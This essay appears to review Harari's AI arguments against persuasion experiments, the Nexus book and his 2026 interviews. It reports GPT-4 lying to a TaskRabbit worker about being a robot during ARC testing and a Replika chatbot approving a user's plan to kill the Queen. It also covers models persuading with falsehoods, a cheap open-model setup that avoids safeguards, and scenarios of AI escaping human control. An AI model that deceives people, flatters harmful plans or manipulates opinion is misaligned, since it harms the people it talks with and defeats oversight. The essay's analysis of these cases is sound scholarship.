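Experiments can show whether AI persuasion works once someone is listening. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Participants rated a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model set up to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive of the standard models, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.76 points compared with a control group. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

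The study appeared in Science in December 2025, alongside one in Nature on candidates. In the Nature paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two main candidates in the American election of 2024 or the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that bots supporting Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and bots supporting Harris moved Trump's voters towards her. The shifts were larger than researchers usually find with video advertisements, and according to a summary of the Nature paper, about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

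Harari had gone further than this and expected AI to be better at persuasion than people, which was a guess when he wrote. The 2026 paper tested it in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people talked by text with an AI or a human and weren't told which. The humans included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

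| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching, the debaters' effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with humans.

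Harari was right that machines would overtake people at persuasion, but he seems to have been wrong that tailored messages would be the reason. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Models were less persuasive when instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values than when instructed to provide facts and evidence.

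The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Under this restriction, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

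The models' claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, but when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% with other instructions. Telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. In 2026, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied.

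This is a problem for the argument that demand limits misinformation. The participants had a conversation about policy and received, along with the facts, some falsehoods they hadn't looked for.

The 2025 experiments also complicate LeCun's case for openness. The researchers took a small open model, had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could do the same without facing any AI company's safeguards.

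### From a conversation to an election

These effects fade. In September 2026, the researchers asked participants from the first three of their 2026 experiments to rate the same issues again, and 2,782 did so, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

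A rough calculation helps to put this in proportion:

average shift = immediate effect × share of voters reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign gets one voter in ten to have a conversation like the ones in the 2026 experiments. That day, average opinion across the electorate moves by 12.9 × 0.10, or 1.29 points. If 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the 2025 experiments, the shift is then 0.52 points. After five to ten months, with 14% of the effect left, the shift is 0.18 points.

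The one-in-ten figure is invented and probably too high, because the researchers paid people to take part and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The points measure agreement with a policy, not votes, and an opposing campaign with the same software would cancel out some of the shift. Still, half a point could matter in a close election, and less of the effect would fade before the vote if a campaign held its conversations in the last week.

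The numbers look quite different for a chatbot that people already use every week, because its owner doesn't have to reach anyone and each new conversation could renew the effect of the last. Whether it would is unknown, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research. But they point out that companies could influence such contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This evidence therefore makes the oracle look like the most dangerous of Harari's five mechanisms, and it's the one that his critic LeCun also worries about.

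### Money, creeds and attachment

Rating an opinion on a scale takes little commitment, so the 2026 researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. Compared with a control group who had chatted about something unrelated, people who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, with a new £1 to give, neither group differed detectably from the control group. Other work that the paper cites finds that AI can persuade people to buy things and sign petitions, though a model that is good at changing opinions isn't necessarily good at changing behaviour.

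The paper also cites experiments in which AI talked people into believing conspiracy theories and others in which it talked them out of believing them. These studies come no closer than this to Harari's AI-written scriptures, and the resemblance is limited because an experiment on separate individuals can't show whether they would form a cult around their new belief.

None of these experiments tests fake intimacy, because every participant was talking to a stranger, usually for less than a quarter of an hour. But they do suggest that warmth matters less than Harari thought, at least at first. Slowing the AI down lowered people's ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points, but lowered their sense of being understood by only about 7. Human persuaders who said they had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied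 on facts.

Months of daily conversation might have a different effect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener trusts, such as friends and doctors. But a companion chatbot could in time become a trusted persuader too.

Fraudsters already work this way by hand. Another of Lemieux's readers, Dylan, was stringing along a scammer who had sent him a "wrong number" text, and had read that such people may chat for weeks or months to build trust before they ask for money. He pointed out that the labour is the expensive part, and that a chatbot would remove it. The scam also avoids MarkW's objection about attention, because the victim answers the first text and keeps writing back.

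## Nexus and Harari's position up to late 2026

In *Nexus*, published in September 2024, Harari offered an explanation of why more information should harm a society and why lies don't simply lose to the truth over time, which he hadn't done in his 2023 essay. The book is a history of information networks (people, documents and machines linked by the information they exchange) from the Stone Age to AI. Its main argument is that humans gain power by cooperating in large networks, and that the way they build those networks inclines them to use the power unwisely.

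### Information connects people

Harari begins by arguing that information sometimes represents reality and sometimes doesn't, but "it always connects". He rejects what he calls the naive view of information, that enough of it leads to truth, and truth leads to power and wisdom, so honest networks should outlast deluded ones. In July 1969, 600 million people watched accurate pictures of two men on the moon and felt a common pride. A video claiming that the landing never happened also turns its viewers into a group. The Bible is wrong about the causes of epidemics, yet it has connected billions of people, who have built temples, run legal systems and fought holy wars together.

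Much of this restates the argument about shared fictions in *Sapiens*. The main addition is bureaucracy. Stories inspire people, but a kingdom also needs records of who owns which field and who has paid tax. The New Zealand Listener's *Yuval Noah Harari’s Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather* (2024) makes fun of Harari for remarking that the *Ramayana*, a Hindu epic, shows little interest in how kingdoms register property.

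For the argument about AI, though, bureaucracy matters more than poetry. The weak point in Harari's 2023 argument was that skill with language doesn't bring the authority of a judge or a central bank. But a loan officer's decision counts because of his position, and a bank can give that position to software. The software then has the bank's authority immediately, without having to persuade anybody.

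### Witches and self-correction

Harari's main example of more information producing more error is the European witch-hunts of about 1500 to 1700. *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Frank S. Robinson's 2026 review for Philosophy Now, recounts how printers flooded Europe with accounts of a vast satanic conspiracy. Courts tortured suspects into confessing to the crimes described in witch-hunting manuals, and the confessions then seemed to prove the manuals right.

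The example refutes the naive view, but it doesn't show that printing was the main cause of the witch hunts. The kinds of evidence judges would accept mattered at least as much as the books printers sold. Presses had spread across Europe by 1500, but the worst persecution came between roughly 1560 and 1630. The Dutch Republic, a centre of the book trade, stopped executing witches early in the seventeenth century.

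The most useful idea in Nexus is the self-correcting mechanism, by which an institution finds and repairs its own errors. Elections, courts and scientific review are examples. According to Kirkus Reviews, Harari praises the American constitution for allowing amendments and contrasts it with holy books that believers consider infallible. He sees a lesson in this for anyone hoping to build an infallible AI. Totalitarian states send all information to the centre, which can't cope with it and has nobody to correct its mistakes.

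The argument in *Nexus* improves on Harari's 2023 slogan that democracy is a conversation. Schliesser had pointed to parties, the press and bureaucracies, and in the book's terms these institutions correct many of a democracy's errors. The danger is therefore that AI will weaken them, for instance if journalists, officials and voters all check their facts with the same model.

Harari also predicts that unless people take extra steps to favour the truth, faster and more plentiful information will probably swamp true accounts, because these are rare and expensive to produce. He lacks evidence for this prediction, and Simon, Altay and Mercier's findings about news habits in rich democracies are evidence against it.

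### AI as a member of the network

Harari argues that AI joins the network as an agent that makes decisions and invents ideas by itself. He contrasted it with a knife in *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), Antonio Jiménez Barca's interview with him for El País that July. A knife can't decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, but an AI weapon on a drone could choose which building to hit and could also invent a new weapon. His example of invention is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with moves that baffled experts.

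Machines can also now pass information to one another without a human in between. Every older network needed a person at each link, because a book can't read another book. Today one program can post a false story, a second can flag it and a third can sell shares because of the flag, all before anyone has read the story. A self-correcting mechanism that relies on people noticing errors may be too slow to keep up.

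However, "by itself" can mean either that nobody approves each decision or that nobody chose the goal. AlphaGo was an agent only in the first sense, because its developers set it the goal of winning at Go. The same limitation applies to the two cases Harari relies on most.

Harari cites Facebook's part in the violence against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, as evidence that even simple AI can act as an agent. The company set its algorithms to maximise engagement, and they learned by trial and error that hatred and fear hold people's attention. Robinson summarises Harari as arguing that Facebook inflamed the killing by actively promoting extremist voices.

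In 2018, United Nations investigators called Facebook a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate. But they also asked for an independent inquiry into how far Facebook posts had led to real violence, and they wanted Myanmar's top generals prosecuted for genocide. Their findings support Harari's claim that the platform helped to spread hatred, though they don't establish how much of the violence would have happened with a neutral feed.

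In a New York Times essay adapted from the book, Harari also writes that the algorithms began to "deliberately" promote such content. *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human* (2024) abridges that essay. People wrote the posts, and people at Facebook chose the algorithm's target. The algorithm contributed a ranking that nobody had specifically requested, which is a decision only in the weaker sense.

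### The worker and the CAPTCHA

In the second case, OpenAI let a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, test GPT-4's abilities before its release. In Harari's version, the testers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It couldn't solve the puzzle, so it contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit, who asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 said that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind" and knows how to manipulate people to achieve its goals.

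The testers' own transcript, ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, changes the story in several ways:

- Hiring a human was the testers' idea. The prompt told the model to hire one to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves such puzzles for a fee. It supplied a TaskRabbit login, a debit card with $250 and the fake name Mary Brown.
- A researcher operated the browser, typing and clicking as the model directed.
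- When the model got stuck at a further CAPTCHA, it planned to give the job to another copy of itself. The researcher deleted that plan and wrote in a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.
- The worker had already opened the account and solved one puzzle before he asked his question, with a laughing emoji. He then solved another, but it had timed out by the time the model returned to the site.

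The model came up with the lie itself. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. Nobody had told it to do either, although the fake name suggested that it should.

The transcript therefore undermines Harari's account of a machine devising a scheme to use a human, but it confirms that a model would deceive someone who asked directly whether it was a machine. This deception is good evidence for his disclosure rule but weak evidence of a theory of mind, since GPT-4's training text contained plenty of excuses.

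Harari also has a stronger example of fake intimacy than Blake Lemoine. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with Sarai, a chatbot on the Replika app that he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it about his plan, it replied that the plan was very wise. Harari concedes that Chail had apparently had mental difficulties before he met the chatbot and that the idea of the assassination was his own. Sarai encouraged a plan he already had, which software that agrees with everything can do without any skill at persuasion.

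The rest of the essay largely repeats what he wrote in 2023, including the demand that bots identify themselves.

### What reviewers made of it

The favourable reviews valued the book mainly as a guide to AI policy. Dennis Duncan of The New York Times called its core "an extended policy brief on A.I.", and thought Harari took too long to reach it but was then useful and well informed (*Pulling Back the Silicon Curtain*). In the journal AI & Society, Manik Konch's *Review of “Nexus”* (2025) called the book timely and incisive, and Harari cautiously optimistic. Daniel Immerwahr, more divided in The Atlantic, credited Harari with writing well "at the scale of the species" but noted his taste for provocative simplifications, as The Week reports. He also wondered whether such a wide view helps anyone see how to avoid a catastrophe (excerpted by Book Marks).

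Justin Smith-Ruiu, in The Washington Post, was among those who objected to Harari's view of truth and power. Harari argues that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were exceptionally strong networks built on exceptionally deluded ideas, and that nothing guaranteed their defeat. But even a deluded regime needs accurate knowledge to make its weapons work, and the Nazis' delusions about race led them to drive out physicists, some of whom helped build the American atomic bomb. Harari can reply that the Soviet Union lasted seven decades, long enough to do enormous harm. His case holds for the short run, but he describes the naive view as a claim about the long run.

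The New Zealand Listener disputes Harari's claim that large-scale democracy was impossible for most of history, pointing to village assemblies and the Roman Republic. The assemblies were too small to refute him. The Republic is a better counterexample, though its citizens had to vote in Rome, which few who lived far away could do.

Killian Fox, in The Guardian, found Nexus a penetrating critique of machine learning but with curious blind spots, including how little it mentions capitalism. This objection weakens the Myanmar case most. Facebook wanted engagement because it sells advertising, and a print newspaper with the same incentive also runs frightening headlines. If the business model caused the harm, lawmakers should regulate advertising, since testing the algorithm for safety would not address the cause.

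Harari also uses the word "AI" too loosely, applying it to a feed that ranks posts, a program that plays one board game, and chatbots that can discuss anything. In an August 2026 interview with The Economist, which the Russian site ИноСМИ translated as *ИИ нас победит* (2026), he stretched the term further by describing cryptocurrency as essentially money that AI created. Bitcoin runs on fixed rules that people wrote, and it neither learns nor invents anything, so by his own definition it is a tool. The loose usage matters because he uses the record of the simple systems to predict what the advanced ones will do.

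### Anything made of words

Harari gave the shortest version of his argument yet at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. He said that if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many humans, so "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". He included the law, books, and religions based on scripture. He asked what happens to Judaism, which in his view gives ultimate authority to words in books, when the greatest expert on those books is an AI (Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026)).

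The inference has the same gap as the operating-system metaphor. A bill and an Act of Parliament may contain identical words, but only the Act is law. A famous story in the Talmud also counts against Harari's use of Judaism as an example. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about the ritual purity of an oven, and a voice from heaven declares him right. The others still overrule him, arguing that the Torah is no longer in heaven and the majority of scholars decides. An AI that had memorised every Jewish text would at best be in Eliezer's position, correct about the law but without the authority to decide it.

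Harari himself made an exception for feelings and for wisdom that words can't express. He said there is "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, and that people may embody such wisdom. Whether humans keep a place in the new world depends on how much they value both. If so, the takeover depends on what people choose to care about. In October he likewise said that AI can take over a religion if its followers think a text ultimately controls everything. This conditional claim is easier to defend than the Davos version, but it doesn't remove the danger. A believer who cares most about prayer may still ask a chatbot what a verse means, and the chatbot then influences the religion without having any authority in it.

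Irene Tracey, the Oxford neuroscientist who chaired the session, compared writing with the Olympics, where people admire sprinters although cars are faster, and said she would value a book by Harari more than one by an AI. Harari answered that humans define themselves by thinking and never did by running. Chess is a counterexample, because it is pure thought and people still follow human champions even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s.

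Harari's second answer was better. He asked whether Tracey would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI that gave better advice. People watch a sport because they care about the person competing, but they hire an adviser for the result. Interest in the person may therefore preserve human literature, as Tracey argued, but it probably won't preserve human work in much of law and finance.

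In Mind Matters' *Harari, Humans, Algorithms, and AI* (2026), a Christian theologian accepts Harari's logic but rejects what he sees as its underlying assumption, that humans are a kind of computer. He argues that an AI could report everything scholars have said about Thomas Aquinas but couldn't match the judgement of an 80-year-old priest who has studied him every morning and spent his life in prayer. Harari, however, had already exempted this kind of wisdom, which goes beyond words, from his argument. The theologian also holds that no AI can be genuinely creative, though AlphaGo's moves ten years earlier were evidence against that.

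### Immigrants and legal persons

In the same speech, Harari compared AIs to immigrants. He said that millions of them would arrive at the speed of light without visas, and that they would take jobs, change the culture and even date people's children. He added that they would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States. He then asked the leaders in the audience whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons.

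A legal person is an entity to which the law gives rights and duties, such as owning property or suing in court. Corporations have this status in many countries, as do some rivers in New Zealand and certain gods in India. Humans make decisions for all of them. Harari argued that an AI could soon run a company with no executives or shareholders. If the United States allowed that, other countries would have to admit such companies or cut themselves off from American finance.

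He is right that this would be new. But an AI doesn't need legal personhood to run a company in practice, because a human director can sign whatever it recommends. Refusing to recognise AIs as persons would have the benefit of keeping a human legally responsible, but it wouldn't keep a human in charge. Harari partly acknowledged this when he said that bots had functioned as persons on social media for at least a decade, although no law had made them persons.

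The immigrant comparison also combines two incompatible fears. If the AIs are loyal to an American company, they are its instruments, and the danger is the company's power. But Harari also told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who invited Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost the country to them. AIs like those mercenaries would be loyal to nobody, and would endanger the company that built them as much as everyone else.

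### Superintelligence

The Vortigern fear, of losing control to AI, dominates Harari's later interviews of 2026. The prologue of *Nexus* already warns of AI that might escape control and "enslave or annihilate us". In 2023, though, Harari had said that civilisation could be in danger even without human-level AI. In the August interview he predicted that AI would prevail over humans within ten years if development kept accelerating. He added that humans were still in control and that this outcome was not inevitable, and he criticised Elon Musk and others for talking as if it were.

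His main example was finance. Few people understand the bond market even now. As AI invents more complex instruments, people will hand over more decisions, until they understand finance no better than cows understand the chequebooks and shares that control their lives. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked whether that would destroy trust, as the 2007–08 crisis had. Harari thought trust would move from people to AI. He may be right while returns are good, but savers have little reason to stay calm when a system they can't understand loses their money.

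This is the old argument about shared fictions with a more plausible mechanism. The baker with the banknote now trusts a machine instead of other people. People gave the machine control because it was better at the job, and it needn't have deceived any of them to get it.

On 5 October, Harari told the journalist Maria Ressa before an audience of 900 in London that history and evolution offer no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens don't control humans, he said, and the gap between humans and AI will probably be at least as big as the gap between chickens and humans (The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026)).

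*Nexus* contradicts him on this. He writes there that humans rule the world because they cooperate flexibly in large numbers, not because they are wise, and that good branding can pass off "a bungling imbecile" as an infallible genius. Plenty of rulers have controlled subjects cleverer than themselves. The chicken comparison is still a fair warning about a much larger gap in intelligence, but on the theory in *Nexus* a very intelligent AI would be dangerous mainly if it could organise people or other machines. The links between machines would then deserve more attention than the intelligence of any single machine.

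His remedy has changed as well. In 2023 he signed the pause letter and then called for limits on releases. When Ressa asked about stopping or pausing AI development, he said that was "obviously not what we advocate", because existing AI can do a lot of good in medicine and transport. He wants companies not to race to superintelligence, which he considers an unsafe and almost religious pursuit. Testing before release can't prevent that race, since a company could build a superintelligent system and use it internally without releasing it.
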